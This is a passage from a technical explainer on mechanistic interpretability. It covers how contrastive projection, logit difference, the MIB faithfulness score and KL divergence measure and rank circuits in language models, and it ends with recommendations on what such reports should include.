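A researcher can multiply an internal vector by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens it promotes most, instead of choosing tokens in advance. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, does this with the difference between two prompts' internal vectors. This method contrasts two prompts rather than two output tokens, and uses the whole vocabulary to describe the effect. For "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", the difference between Phi-2's internal vectors promotes "delicious" and "crispy" in one direction and "grooming" in the other.

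Tuomi then tested four such contrasts, including one between a speaker of French and a speaker of Japanese, in five Pythia-410M models trained from different random seeds. On average, two models shared only one or two of their top ten tokens. But when Tuomi chose a group of tokens for each side of a contrast and compared the two groups, the difference had the expected sign in all 20 cases, and its size ranged from 2.8 to 5.9 logits.

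Four clear contrasts in a small model are limited evidence, but they support choosing the target and comparison set before looking at the results. The top tokens may reflect one trained network rather than the distinction being tested. For example, "Québec" and "Belgium" both fit the French side of the French–Japanese contrast, but "Québec" ranked near the top in one model and "Belgium" in another.

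### Scoring whole circuits

Researchers also use these measures to decide which of several circuits is best. The benchmark *MIB* scores a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ by its faithfulness,

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the answers to the original and the altered prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. A circuit that matches the full model's logit difference gets 1. *MIB* computes $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and derives two scores from the resulting curve. The area under the curve rewards circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1 penalises any departure from the full model. A circuit that omits the negative heads and reaches $f=1.2$ improves the first score and worsens the second.

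This settles an old ambiguity about whether a circuit should perform well or resemble the model. But both scores still rest on one logit difference, so a circuit can score perfectly without the components that make the model produce a name. *MIB* notes in a footnote that no choice of $m$ is perfect and that the measure "defines the task". When the models could generate any token, GPT-2 small gave the right name on 92% of IOI prompts, but the much larger Llama-3.1 8B did so on only 69%. If Llama sometimes produced another word instead of the wrong name, the logit difference won't explain those failures.

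Dividing by the full model's effect can produce extreme scores on single prompts. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a verb-agreement prompt on which a circuit of 31 connections missed the ideal score of 1 by 0.27, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80. Such extreme scores usually occurred when the full model's effect was near zero, so dividing by it turned a small discrepancy into a huge ratio. Reporting the undivided difference as well would prevent readers from mistaking these extreme scores for a failure of the circuit.

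Geng and colleagues tested whether these scores select the right circuit. They ran four automatic circuit-finding methods on four tasks in pretrained models, including the IOI task, and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the better score also better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, KL divergence gave the worse circuit the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the circuit-finding method.

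Over all four methods, the three measures did about equally badly:

| Measure | Pairs in which it preferred the worse circuit |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 18.0% |
| Probability difference | 17.6% |
| Logit difference | 16.4% |

Many of these mistakes were small. With KL, the wrongly preferred circuit was on average only one or two percentage points worse at reproducing the model's behaviour. But KL's error rate rose to 27.6% when Geng and colleagues used average activations in place of the missing components, and to 41.2% when they used zeros. The choice of replacement therefore affected the error rate far more than the choice of measure.

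They attribute the errors partly to the replacements, which give the circuit different inputs from those it receives in the intact model. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that KL had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals outside both circuits. KL then ranked the better circuit higher in 96 of the pairs. This is strong evidence for their explanation in those cases, although they searched up to 50 sets of signals per pair for one that worked.

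Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since this takes little extra work once the model has run, and treat agreement between them as stronger evidence. This is a sensible way to catch the flaws of a particular measure, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the intervention, which affects every measure. Across the three kinds of replacement, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of Geng and colleagues' 15,948 comparisons.

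### What to report

A report on a component should name the target and the foil, or the set of tokens that takes the foil's place and how it weights them. It should also say what the intervention replaced and with what. The logit difference then needs at least three other numbers beside it: the contributions to the target's and the foil's logits, both measured from the vocabulary average, and one measure that responds to shared contributions. For the toy model, such a report could look like this:

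| Component | "Mary", centred | "John", centred | Logit difference | Fall in log-probability of "Mary" when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.13 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 |
| E | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.11 |

The last column could instead give the log-odds, which saturate less when the model is confident. KL divergence would suit a study with no particular target, but it would not show that removing E helps "Mary".

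In this table, A and D still differ only in the size of their effects. But removing A lowers the log-probability of "Alice", a name that isn't in the prompt, while removing D raises it by 0.77.
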